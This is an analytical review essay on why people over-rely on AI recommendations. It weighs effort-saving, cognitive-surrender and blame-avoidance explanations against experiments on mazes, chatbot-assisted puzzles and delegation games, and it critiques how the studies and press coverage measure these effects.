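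The researchers ran five online experiments with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 83.5 per cent for people working alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's route to the exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could find the mistake. They measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

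The first experiment, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. When no route was shown, participants overrelied on the machine more in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference in either, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. It did reduce overreliance in the largest mazes, where finding a route takes a long time and following a highlighted one is comparatively quick.

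In the second experiment, some participants saw the route only as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". They overrelied more than people who saw the route highlighted, and about as much as people who saw no route at all. A third, exploratory experiment included a version in which the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but there were only 15 people in that group.

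These changes reduced the effort of checking, but they also made checks more likely to succeed. A participant who tries to check but loses her place in a list of directions and misses the error counts as overrelying, just like someone who never looked. The first three experiments therefore can't show how often people chose not to check.

The fourth experiment is better evidence that overreliance can be a choice. Its 114 participants worked on the largest mazes, earning one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The mazes were equally hard in both halves, but people overrelied less when they stood to earn more, so at least some of their overreliance must have come from a decision about how much effort to make.

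The last experiment measured how much people valued the effort an explanation saved. Its 76 participants chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. They gave up more credits for explanations that saved them more work, about 17 more in medium-sized mazes than in small ones and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

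These results support the view that people save effort sensibly, but only under conditions that favor it. Little was at stake, and the explanations exposed every error, which real explanations often fail to do. The researchers also limited the number of mazes to avoid tiring people, so they didn't test whether checking takes more effort when people are fatigued.

Vasconcelos and colleagues mention an earlier study in which explanations were of little use because clinicians had no time to read them for individual predictions. The clinicians asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. Under the checking rule, this would give them a good estimate of q, so they wouldn't have to spend the effort c on every patient. Their request is sensible as long as the tool performs as well on their patients as it did in the validation.

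### Do people know what they are saving?

People can save effort sensibly only if they know roughly how much they are saving. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found that people get this badly wrong on simple tasks. Their three preregistered studies had 2,691 participants. The tasks included adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake and writing a review of a water bottle. Each had an easy and a harder version, and people could do even the harder ones in under five minutes.

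In the first study, 498 people did four tasks each and could ask a chatbot for help. They used it on 47 per cent of the tasks, whereas people in a separate group said they would want AI for 33 per cent. The gap was wider for the easy versions of the tasks, where the figures were 38 and 20 per cent.

The second study measured how much time the chatbot saved. One group of 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take, and another 1,001 people did them, randomly assigned to work alone or with the chatbot. The first group expected AI to cut the average time from 99 seconds to 43.3, a saving of 55.7 seconds. The second group took 93.7 seconds alone and 86.2 with AI, a saving of 7.5 seconds, which was too small to be statistically significant. On the easy versions, people took 10 seconds longer with AI.

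Participants judged their own speed fairly well but greatly underestimated how long it takes to use a chatbot. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, and dealing with the answer took another 37.6. They also overestimated how much mental effort they would save, though by less, predicting 0.90 points on a seven-point scale when the real saving was 0.62. They expected to save much less time when the help came from another, highly intelligent participant, so general optimism about getting help doesn't explain their mistake about time.

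Using the chatbot first didn't correct the mistake. In the third study, 592 people began by doing two tasks with the chatbot, doing two tasks alone or filling in a personality questionnaire. They then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. The group that started with the chatbot used it on 44.5 per cent of these tasks, compared with 27.7 per cent for the group that started alone. The group that started with the chatbot was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

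A defender of the sensible-economy view could reply that the chatbot did reduce mental effort in the second study, and that some people may willingly spend a few extra seconds to think less. The chatbot may also have improved participants' answers. Yu and colleagues discarded wrong or careless answers before they compared the times, which made up 4.74 per cent of the answers from people working alone and 2.32 per cent from people with AI. The comparison of times therefore leaves out one benefit of using the chatbot. The researchers also didn't control how much participants stood to gain from working quickly or well.

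Using the chatbot may also be a reasonable habit, even if it wastes time on the easiest tasks. AI slowed people down on the easy versions but saved a little time on average, so it must have saved time on the harder ones. Someone who stopped before every task to decide whether AI would help might lose more time than she gained.

The clerk also differs from the participants in these studies, who had to open a chatbot and tell it what they wanted, which took up more than half of their time with it. She already has a recommendation at the top of the file and needs only to press "confirm", so she is unlikely to misjudge whether accepting it is quicker than deciding for herself.

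But if these replies count any acceptance as sensible given what the person believed, the view can't be proved wrong, because a defender can always suppose a belief that fits. To test it, researchers have to find out what people believe about time, effort and errors, and then see whether they act accordingly. The third study offers some support of this kind, since people who used the chatbot and people who worked alone both tended to say that they had chosen the faster way. They were taking time into account, but some of them were wrong about which way was faster.

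The clerk is more likely to misjudge the machine's error rate than the time it takes to press a button. Once she stops checking, she learns of a mistake only when somebody complains. If claimants appeal against one wrong ruling in four, a machine that errs on 5 per cent of files will seem to her to err on just over 1 per cent. She would then check too little by her own standards, even if she cared about every claimant's loss as much as her own.

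## The view that fluent AI answers displace thinking

On the second explanation, the clerk considers checking the machine's answer and decides against it. On the third, the answer is so complete and well worded that she accepts it before weighing up anything. Shaw and Nave (2026), of the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, call this cognitive surrender in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They released the paper as a preprint in January 2026, before journal review.

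### A third system of reasoning

Many psychologists divide thinking into two kinds, which Daniel Kahneman described in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* as the fast, intuitive System 1 and the slow, deliberate System 2. In many versions of the theory, a person first has an intuitive answer and deliberates only if she notices a conflict or feels unsure.

Shaw and Nave object that these theories assume all thinking happens inside the brain. They add a System 3, which is reasoning that a machine does outside the brain. They define it as automated, data-driven, and dynamic, meaning it responds to what the user does. Their definition covers recommendation systems as well as chatbots, so it would include the clerk's software.

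Shaw and Nave distinguish two ways of using System 3. In cognitive offloading, a person gives the machine part of the work but keeps control of the reasoning, as the clerk does when the software adds up a claimant's payslips. In cognitive surrender, the person glances at the problem, turns to the machine and adopts its answer as their own without checking it. They define surrender as a tendency to defer "judgment, effort, and responsibility" to the machine's output, particularly when that output is fluent, confident or easy to get.

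Shaw and Nave think a fluent, confident answer seems authoritative and so removes the doubt that normally makes people deliberate. If they are right, the clerk may not know that she has deferred to the machine, whereas on the second explanation she skips the check because it isn't worth her while. But they accept that surrender can be rational, since deferring to a system that is right more often than oneself may be the best policy. The two explanations can therefore predict the same behaviour, and to tell them apart, researchers need to know what went on in the person's mind.

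Shaw and Nave also distinguish surrender from automation bias, an older term for relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of seeking other information. They see automation bias as specific errors and surrender as a broader dependence.

Other researchers agree that AI changes how people think but dispute the theory. In *Before You Think*, Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue that the theory faces significant challenges in its present form, and they prefer a rival account called System 0. They are defending their own idea, since all four helped propose System 0 in 2024. The experiments cannot settle this dispute, because someone could accept every result and still regard the chatbot as a source of advice, like a colleague or a book, rather than as a third system of human thought.

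### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments with puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. ČT24's *Lidé kapitulují před AI, varuje výzkum před dalekosáhlými dopady*, a Czech news report on the research, gives an example. If five AIs write five programs in five minutes, how long would 100 AIs take to write 100 programs? The answer is five minutes, but many people think of 100.

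Participants answered seven puzzles and could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a window beside the puzzles. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants could ignore or overrule the chatbot.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. Those 121 got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. The others got 71.0 per cent right when the chatbot's advice was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was faulty, including puzzles on which they never opened the chat. They opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of the accurate advice and 79.8 per cent of the faulty advice.

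Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reported that people accepted wrong AI answers 80 per cent of the time, but this figure covers only the puzzles on which they chose to consult the chatbot. They consulted it on 52.8 per cent of the puzzles for which its advice was faulty, so they followed faulty advice on about 42 per cent of all such puzzles.

### Agreement and deference

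Even the 80 per cent figure doesn't measure how often people deferred to the chatbot. If a participant thinks the answer is 100 minutes and the chatbot gives the same answer when she checks, she counts as following faulty advice, although she had already reached that answer herself.

The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a cleaner measure, because the researchers randomly assigned who had the chatbot. This 14.3-point fall covers all the puzzles, including those on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot made no difference to those, faulty advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted it. So people followed about 80 of every 100 pieces of faulty advice they read, but only about 27 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. On most of the other 53 puzzles they would have been wrong anyway, though some may still have deferred to the chatbot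 because they had no answer of their own or had a different wrong one.

Shaw and Nave measure surrender mainly by comparing accuracy under accurate and faulty advice. They report a Cohen's h of 0.81. This statistic measures the gap between two proportions, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. But about 25 of the 39.5 percentage points in this gap come from people doing better with accurate advice than with no advice. A participant who worked through the chatbot's explanation and saw that it was right would widen the gap as much as one who copied the answer. Comparing faulty advice with no advice gives an h of only about 0.3.

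Shaw and Nave also combined the data from all three experiments, which had 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials (each trial was one person's attempt at one puzzle). They found that people who used the chatbot more had scores that depended more on its accuracy. Some pattern like this was inevitable, since the chatbot's answers can't affect the scores of people who never open it.

The same problem affects Shaw and Nave's findings about who surrenders. In the combined data, people who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to adopt faulty answers, as were people who enjoy mental effort. Shaw and Nave conclude that both groups are less prone to surrender. But people in these groups may simply solve more of the puzzles themselves, and so reject the tempting wrong answer more often, whoever gives it.

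### The 30-second limit

The second experiment tested whether people surrender more when they are short of time. Of its 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had as long as they liked. Everyone could use the chatbot except on one puzzle, placed at random, which showed how well they did alone.

ČT24 reported that people depended on the AI most when they had little time. The main results of the experiment don't support this.

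| | No time limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed accurate advice, when they consulted it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed faulty advice, when they consulted it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Correct without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles, but they didn't use the chatbot more often or follow its faulty advice more often. However, the limit may have prevented some people from using it, since Yu and colleagues' participants took longer than 30 seconds on average just to write a prompt, which the clerk doesn't have to do.

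The combined analysis gives some support to the idea that time pressure increases surrender. It covered the trials in which participants consulted the chatbot and received faulty advice. Shaw and Nave counted a trial as surrender if the participant followed the advice, as offloading if the participant rejected it and answered correctly, and as a failed override if the participant rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. The odds of surrender rather than offloading were 3.19 times as high under the time limit (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88), so the data fit anything from almost no change to a very large increase.

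Most of that change came from a fall in offloading. The time limit cut the share of trials that counted as offloading by about 12 points, to 6.2 per cent, and raised failed overrides by about 8 points, to 13.8 per cent. Surrender made up the remaining 80 per cent, compared with about 76 per cent without the limit. Under the limit, people rejected faulty advice nearly as often, but they were much less likely to find the right answer when they did. The Brazilian magazine Exame mistook the size of the fall in offloading for the resulting share, reporting in *Usuários de IA abrem mão do pensamento crítico e aceitam respostas erradas* (2026) that 12 per cent of people corrected the AI under the time limit.

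Shaw and Nave also conclude that accurate AI protects people from the effects of time pressure. Under the time limit, when the chatbot's advice was accurate, participants who used it at least twice got 71.3 per cent of puzzles right, compared with 34.0 per cent for those who used it once or never. But people chose how much to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In the combined analysis, having an accurate chatbot available did not reduce the harm on average, because the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both for people with no chatbot and for people with an accurate one.

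### Pay and feedback

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people think harder. They gave 238 of the 450 participants 20 cents for each correct answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. The others got no bonuses or feedback.

Participants with pay and feedback overrode 42.3 per cent of the faulty advice they consulted, compared with 20.0 per cent in the other group. They also followed slightly more of the accurate advice, 92.2 per cent compared with 87.6. They had therefore become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious of the chatbot. If fluent answers displaced thinking altogether, a bonus of 20 cents should have made little difference. The result fits the second explanation well, because people made more effort when they had more to gain. Shaw and Nave, however, stress that surrender persisted,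 as people still followed more than half of the faulty advice.

The researchers can't tell whether the money or the feedback mattered more, because participants received both or neither. Feedback also let people learn that the chatbot was often wrong. Someone who starts with a high opinion of chatbots, perhaps from using them at home, would sensibly rely on this one less after seeing it make a few mistakes.

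The improvement looks smaller when accuracy with faulty advice is set against accuracy with no advice.

| Group | Correct without AI | Correct with accurate AI | Correct with faulty AI | Share of correct answers lost to faulty AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 31% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 28% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 29% |

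The last column shows the fall in accuracy as a share of people's unaided accuracy, and it hardly differs between the groups. Pay and feedback made people much better at the puzzles, which gave them more reason to disagree with a wrong answer. This could explain much of the rise in overrides. However, the unaided figures in the third experiment come from only one puzzle per person, so a moderate fall in deference could have gone unnoticed.

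### Confidence in borrowed answers

People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people without it. Part of this 11.7-point gap was justified by better results. If half of the advice was accurate, people with the chatbot got about 51 per cent of the puzzles right, some 5 points more than people working alone, so their confidence rose about twice as much as their accuracy.

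The third experiment provides better evidence of misplaced confidence, because participants rated each answer separately. They were more confident on puzzles where they could use the chatbot (82.2) than on the one where they couldn't (77.5), and they were no less confident when its advice was faulty. Still, the answers they felt surer about were more likely to be right.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) report a similar result in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, in which people planned events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. In the first experiment, 200 participants could choose whether to see a plan written by ChatGPT. In the second, the researchers randomly selected which of 300 participants received one. Receiving the plan made people more confident in the AI and in themselves. The random assignment matters because the people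 who chose to see the plan in the first experiment were already more confident in the AI and less confident in themselves.

The researchers removed an important step from each AI plan to see whether people would notice. In the instructions for the first experiment, they warned people that such systems can make mistakes and suggested checking important information. People who took the AI's advice wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed important information. A long answer may make people feel that they have covered everything.

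These results also cast doubt on Shaw and Nave's finding that people who trust AI more are more likely to surrender. Their participants completed the trust questionnaire after the puzzles. If taking advice makes people more confident in the AI, as Colombatto and colleagues found, some participants may have trusted the chatbot because they had relied on it.

AI advice may also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), this happens even when the advice is wrong and people can earn money for accuracy. For the clerk, saying "I don't know" might mean sending a file to a colleague, and she might send fewer files if each one came with a confident recommendation. But the researchers designed the chatbot to be almost always wrong. They did not test one that was usually right or measure whether people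 checked the chatbot's answers.

### Whether people stop thinking

Press coverage has presented surrender as an established fact, as in the headline *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Shaw and Nave's experiments show that faulty advice leads people to wrong answers, but not that people stop thinking. A participant might read the chatbot's explanation closely and find it convincing, or look for a mistake and not find one. Shaw and Nave would count her as surrendering either way, because they classified trials by the final answer.

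Other measurements could reveal more about whether people think before accepting an answer. Shaw and Nave expect people who surrender to give shorter justifications, but their participants gave numerical answers and did not have to justify them. Response times could also help, because people who accept an answer without thought should respond soon after reading it. The researchers planned to analyse response times but report none in the main text. Asking participants for their own answer before they see the chatbot's would let the researchers separate those who agreed with it from those who changed their minds.

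Shaw and Nave didn't vary how fluent the chatbot was. To find out whether polished answers displace thinking, researchers could give some people a wrong answer in polished language and others the same answer in clumsy or hesitant language. If both groups followed it equally often, the wording could not be the cause. Shaw and Nave think that fluency and presentation probably affect how readily people surrender.

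Researchers have begun to use the idea of surrender to explain results outside the laboratory. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and what they learned from them. It attributes this to surrender on a large scale, partly because calculators and search engines did not cause a similar loss of knowledge. But a student who cares more about finishing the homework than about learning from it might deliberately let the AI do it, and she would also spend less time and learn less.

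Closed survey questions may not reveal whether people have surrendered their judgment to AI. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes a project in which software engineering students worked with AI in teams. Almost all of them said in surveys that it had helped them reach their goals or save time. The closed questions did not detect surrender, but it emerged when participants described their experience in their own words. No proper measure of it exists yet, and the researchers hope to base one on those descriptions.

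### Surrendering responsibility

Shaw and Nave include responsibility in their definition of surrender but didn't measure it. They never asked participants whether they felt responsible for their answers, and a wrong answer to a puzzle harmed nobody. They warn that uncritical use of AI in medicine, law or finance could lead to a lack of personal accountability, but their experiments didn't test this.

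Their theory could even predict the opposite, because they suggest that people who surrender may mistake the AI's reasoning for their own. If that happened to the clerk, she would regard a refusal as her own decision and might feel fully responsible for it, even though the software had determined it. The students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* instead described an emotional disconnect, which might make a person feel less responsible for her work. Unlike the clerk, she would at least know that the work was not entirely hers.

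## The view that people hand over decisions to escape blame

The fourth explanation is that people hand over a decision because they don't want to answer for it. Losing responsibility is then the purpose of the handover, whereas on the other accounts it could only be a side effect. In the checking rule, a smaller share of the loss, s, only gives the clerk less reason to check. If the fourth explanation is right, she would want to be rid of a painful file even if it needed no checking.

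### Delegating to other people

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, quote Machiavelli's advice that princes should leave unpopular measures to others and grant favours themselves. To test whether this works, they had students in Zurich play a game in groups of four, with each point worth three Swiss francs. The first player could split 20 points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for himself and the second player but only 1 each for the other two, the receivers. He could also pass the choice to the second player, who gained just as much from the unfair split. Afterwards one receiver, drawn at random, could give up a point to take away as many as seven from the others.

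In another version, the first player could pass the choice only to a computerised die, which picked the unfair split 40 per cent of the time.

| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from first player | Points taken from second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| First player passed the choice on, and second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player chose it, though he could have used the die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
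| First player used the die, and it came up unfair | 2.98 | 0.68 |

The first player escaped about 70 per cent of the punishment by passing the choice to another person. Many first players seem to have expected this. When receivers could punish, 56 per cent passed the choice on, compared with only 17 per cent when nobody could punish. Choosing between two splits takes almost no effort, so a wish to save effort can't explain the difference. A guilty conscience doesn't explain much of it either, because 66 per cent took the unfair split themselves when nobody could punish.

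First players who delegated the choice also earned more points, averaging 5.93, compared with 4.80 for those who chose fairly and 4.73 for those who chose unfairly. When a separate set of students played ten rounds, delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first five to 66 per cent in the last five, and the receivers didn't punish it more over time.

Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a formula for who deserves the blame. A player is responsible for the unfair split to the extent that his action made it more likely. Let p be the probability of an unfair split before anyone acts, and β (beta) the probability that the second player chooses it if he gets the choice. If the first player passes the choice on and the second player is unfair, the first player's share of responsibility is

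(β − p) / (1 − p)

and the second player has the rest. In the experiment, 39 per cent of groups ended with the unfair split, and 40 per cent of second players chose it when they could. Passing the choice on therefore barely changed the odds, and the first player's share comes to about 2 per cent. Yet he received a quarter of the punishment that fell on the two of them. The formula really depends on what receivers expect, so perhaps they expected second players to be greedier than they were. Or perhaps they blamed him for giving up the chance to be fair. Even so, the formula predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal payoffs or unkind intentions.

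The die is closer to a machine than the second player is, since it has no intentions and nobody can fine it. Using the die reduced the first player's punishment by about a third, less than handing the decision to the second player did. Fewer first players used the die (39 per cent) than handed over the decision to the second player (56 per cent), but with so few groups the difference could be chance.

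Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that people can blame an intermediary who has no power to be fair. The intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes, but receivers still punished the intermediary more, and the delegator less, than when the delegator chose an unfair outcome directly. Receivers did not punish the intermediary more when the intermediary could only start a random draw. People may therefore need to see an intermediary make some kind of choice before they shift the blame, which raises the question of whether they would see a computer's recommendation as a choice.

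Blame shifting can also backfire. In an experiment that Garofalo and Rott report in *Shifting blame?*, the decision maker always made the decision, but a spokesperson sometimes announced it. When blame could be shifted, receivers punished both more for an unfair decision if the spokesperson announced it. An office that makes its own policy but announces it through a computer might get a similar reaction.

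### Delegating without the threat of punishment

In *Do I care if others lie?*, Kandul and Kirchkamp (2016) ran a game with 204 participants in which nobody could punish anyone. Two senders knew which of five boxes held the prizes, and one of them told a receiver which to open. Sometimes the senders' prize was in the same box as the receiver's, but when it was in a different box, the senders could win €8 each only by misleading the receiver. Each sender chose a box to recommend and also said whether to send that message or the other sender's.

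Senders delegated 31 per cent of the time when they stood to gain from a lie and 10 per cent when they didn't. They had to choose a message either way, so delegating saved them no work. Among senders who stood to gain, those who had written a truthful message delegated 47 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those who had written a lie. Delegating gave the truthful senders a chance to gain from someone else's lie.

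Kandul and Kirchkamp didn't ask about guilt, but they let senders give money to a new receiver afterwards. They had expected people who delegated to give less than people who lied directly, because an indirect lie should leave less to make up for. Instead, those who delegated gave more. Delegating may not have cleared their consciences, or more generous people may have been more likely to delegate.

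Mary Steffel, a marketing researcher, and her colleagues studied more ordinary choices, such as booking a hotel or ordering a meal. According to Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when choosing for someone else as when choosing for themselves. If people delegated only to save effort, it shouldn't matter whom the choice was for. The World Economic Forum's *Delegation dilemma* (2016) adds that people felt worse about decisions with bad outcomes when those outcomes affected others.

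The World Economic Forum's *With great power, comes great responsibility* (2016) reports that people choosing a delegate cared whether that person had the authority to take responsibility, and cared little about expertise. Participants delegated less when they would remain officially responsible, and they avoided delegating to people of lower status because they thought the blame would come back to them.

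On this view, software is a poor delegate because it has no rank and the clerk's name is still on the letter. She may be able to shift more of the blame to her superiors if they endorse the system, because she can then say that she followed the office's procedure.

People also delegate to avoid blaming themselves. In *Delegating Decisions*, Steffel and Williams report eight experiments in which consumers handed over difficult choices regardless of how important the choice was or how much expertise the other person had. People who expected to be disappointed with the outcome were more likely to delegate, but only expecting to regret their own decision led directly to delegation. Difficult choices take more thought and are also easier to get wrong and regret, which makes these experiments less useful for separating the wish to avoid blame from the wish to avoid effort.

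### Blaming people who use machines

After the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa's fares rose sharply, and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that companies can't hide behind algorithms. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether people can escape blame by handing decisions to machines.

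The study's 149 participants first solved ten picture puzzles each. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus, which depended on one randomly chosen puzzle. The delegate was another participant for 76 people and, for the other 73, an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. Everyone then said how much they would add to or take from the payment of the person who had decided for them, up to 40 units (€4), depending on whether that person had delegated and whether the answer was right.

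| Kind of delegate and outcome | Average reward for using own answers | Average reward for delegating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, right answer | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.66 |
| Human, wrong answer | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 |
| Machine, right answer | 23.78 | 27.00 | 3.22 |
| Machine, wrong answer | 8.53 | 12.96 | 4.43 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people shifted blame for a bad outcome to a machine but not to another person. That goes beyond their evidence, because they tested the human and machine groups separately. Chance alone can make one difference significant and another not, and these two differences are 3.46 units apart, or about 35 cents.

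Participants also gave more to people who had used the machine when the answer was right. That difference was not significant either, but it was nearly as large as the one for wrong answers. Perhaps participants approved of using the machine in general, rather than being more lenient about wrong answers in particular. The "blame" was also mild, since participants still rewarded people on average when the answer was wrong.

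Feier and colleagues measured blame from others and delegation, but not how responsible anyone felt. Among those who could delegate to a machine, 56.2 per cent did so, compared with 46.1 per cent of those who could delegate to a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Delegating saved no effort, since everyone had already done the puzzles. The best predictor of delegation was how many mistakes people thought they had made. Most people seem to have wanted the other participant to get the bonus, which is a different motive from avoiding effort or blame.

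### Feeling less responsible with a machine

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, measured how responsible and guilty people felt as well as what they chose. Their 399 participants played a game in which deciders could take €12 each and leave a recipient €2, or give everyone €10. Some deciders chose alone. Others shared the decision with a second person or with a computer that made the selfish choice as often as people had in earlier sessions. When the decision was shared, the selfish split went ahead only if both chose it.

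Kirchkamp and Strobel expected a computer to be a worse excuse than a person, because it has no free will and cannot suffer blame, but the average ratings they collected suggest it was just as good. People who shared the choice with another person rated their responsibility for the outcome 14 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who chose alone. Those who shared it with a computer gave ratings 2.4 points lower than those who shared it with a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

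Guilt and behaviour changed less. Deciders felt about as guilty at the thought of the selfish outcome whether they chose alone, with a person or with a computer, although the estimates are uncertain by about 11 points either way. They chose selfishly most often with a human partner and least often alone, but the differences were not significant. The researchers assigned people to share the decision, so the results cannot show whether anyone would seek out a computer to escape blame.

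*Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017), a conference summary of the experiment, reported a strong effect on felt responsibility. In the later paper, the only clear difference between human and computer partners was in how responsible deciders felt for the partner's earnings. When a computer made the second choice, a person with no say still received the second decider's money, and the remaining decider felt 18.7 points more responsible for that person's earnings than with a human partner.

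In two experiments with 5,639 participants in total, Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, let people decide about a donation to charity themselves or leave the decision to an AI or another person. They delegated more when the available delegate was an AI. Those who delegated felt less responsible than those who decided, and the difference was larger when the delegate was an AI. But people who cared less about the donation may have been more willing to delegate it, which may partly explain why those who delegated felt less responsible. The donation also did good whatever was decided, so it would be hard to blame anyone for the decision.

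When the donation was real, participants adjusted their beliefs about the AI's abilities in ways that helped justify handing over the decision. This complicates the view that people save effort sensibly. If the clerk wants to be rid of the file and so persuades herself that the software rarely errs, skipping the check will look like a sensible way to save effort, even to her.

*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which people divided $10 between themselves and a recipient. They could bring ChatGPT into the decision, and about 35 per cent did so, although this made the experiment much longer. People trying to save effort would be expected to decide alone, but curiosity about ChatGPT might also lead people to involve it. The researchers therefore compared it with an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps, to isolate the effect of seeing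 the AI as responsible. People who involved the AI also gave significantly less money. ChatGPT may have made selfishness easier, or selfish people may have been more likely to involve it.

### Reluctance to use machines

People are often reluctant to give moral decisions to machines, though they should be keen to if machines made ideal scapegoats. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which people could let either a person or a computer make a decision that affected someone else's money. The computer reproduced how people had played the same game earlier, so it was no worse at it than a person. Only 26.5 per cent chose the computer. Impartial observers also gave larger rewards to those who chose the person, whatever the outcome.

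Gogoll and Uhl later worked with Feier on the puzzle experiment, where the machine did at least as well as the human delegate. The results may conflict partly because Gogoll and Uhl's participants could pick a human instead of the computer, whereas Feier's and Hüholt's were each offered only one kind of delegate. People may prefer a human to a machine for a moral decision and still prefer a machine to deciding alone. The clerk usually has to choose between the software on her screen and deciding alone, because her colleagues have 80 files of their own.

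Worry about other people's opinions can also make someone use a machine less. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, asked 220 Americans to identify 50 blurred images. After each answer, they saw an AI's suggestion and could switch to it. The AI was right 85 per cent of the time. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their final answer to one randomly chosen image was correct.

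All the participants then had to join a video call of a minute or two, in which Almog told them whether they had won. He had told half of them beforehand that he would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average. He used neutral language, and the review did not affect pay. The people who expected it switched in 4.5 percentage points fewer rounds than the others, who switched in 44 per cent. Their final accuracy was 78.2 per cent, compared with 80.9 per cent for the others. They were also more likely to say that the call made them uncomfortable (42 people compared with 27).

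Participants gave up a better chance of a bonus to make a slightly better impression on a stranger. In an exploratory analysis, ethnic minority participants accounted for the effect and white participants showed no response, but these groups were small.

The experiment contradicts a simple version of the blame view, in which being watched always makes people rely more on the machine. But Almog reviewed how much people used the AI, not how many mistakes they made. He also cites research by Alex Albright suggesting that algorithmic recommendations protect judges from blame when a mistake becomes public. The clerk's behaviour may therefore depend on what her supervisor checks. If he examines only the overrides that went wrong, she is safer confirming the machine's recommendations. If he counts how often she confirms, she may override a few sound recommendations to look independent.

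### Raising the stakes

If people check more when a mistake has worse consequences, higher stakes should reduce overreliance, as they did in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze tasks. But higher stakes can also mean more blame, which might make people stick with the machine's answer.

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) found some evidence for this view. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease from X-rays of virtual creatures, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong on 12 of 40 images. Johnson told 28 of them that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, and offered them a £4.50 bonus that would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90 per cent. The other 24 read that the disease was mild and easy to treat, and their £1.50 bonus would shrink only if their accuracy fell below 75 per cent.

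With the AI's advice, the high-stakes group took longer over each image and gave significantly more wrong answers when the AI was wrong. Johnson calls these wrong answers overreliance, but they include errors that people would have made anyway. A narrower measure covers only the images that a person had diagnosed correctly alone and the AI then got wrong. The median participant kept the right answer on 42 per cent of these in the low-stakes group and 33 per cent in the high-stakes group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054), so it remains uncertain whether higher stakes made people more likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

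A wish to save effort would not by itself predict this pattern, because people worked longer and did no better. Johnson suggests that the task left them unsure of their own judgment and that, under pressure, they may have deferred to the AI to spread the responsibility. But he did not measure responsibility, and the patients were imaginary creatures, so nobody would have blamed participants for a wrong diagnosis. The two groups also rated the diagnoses as equally important, so the life-threatening disease may not have raised the stakes much for them. Closer checking could also expose the AI's mistakes in the mazes, but a second look at an ambiguous X-ray may not settle the diagnosis.

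### Telling blame avoidance from effort saving

The two views make different predictions when the work stays the same and the consequences change. People who want to save effort should hand over the decisions that take the most work, while people who want to avoid blame should hand over those that could visibly harm someone else, however easy they are. There is good evidence for the second pattern when people delegate to other people. The threat of punishment tripled delegation in Bartling and Fischbacher's game, and the temptation to lie tripled it in Kandul and Kirchkamp's, although the choices were no harder.

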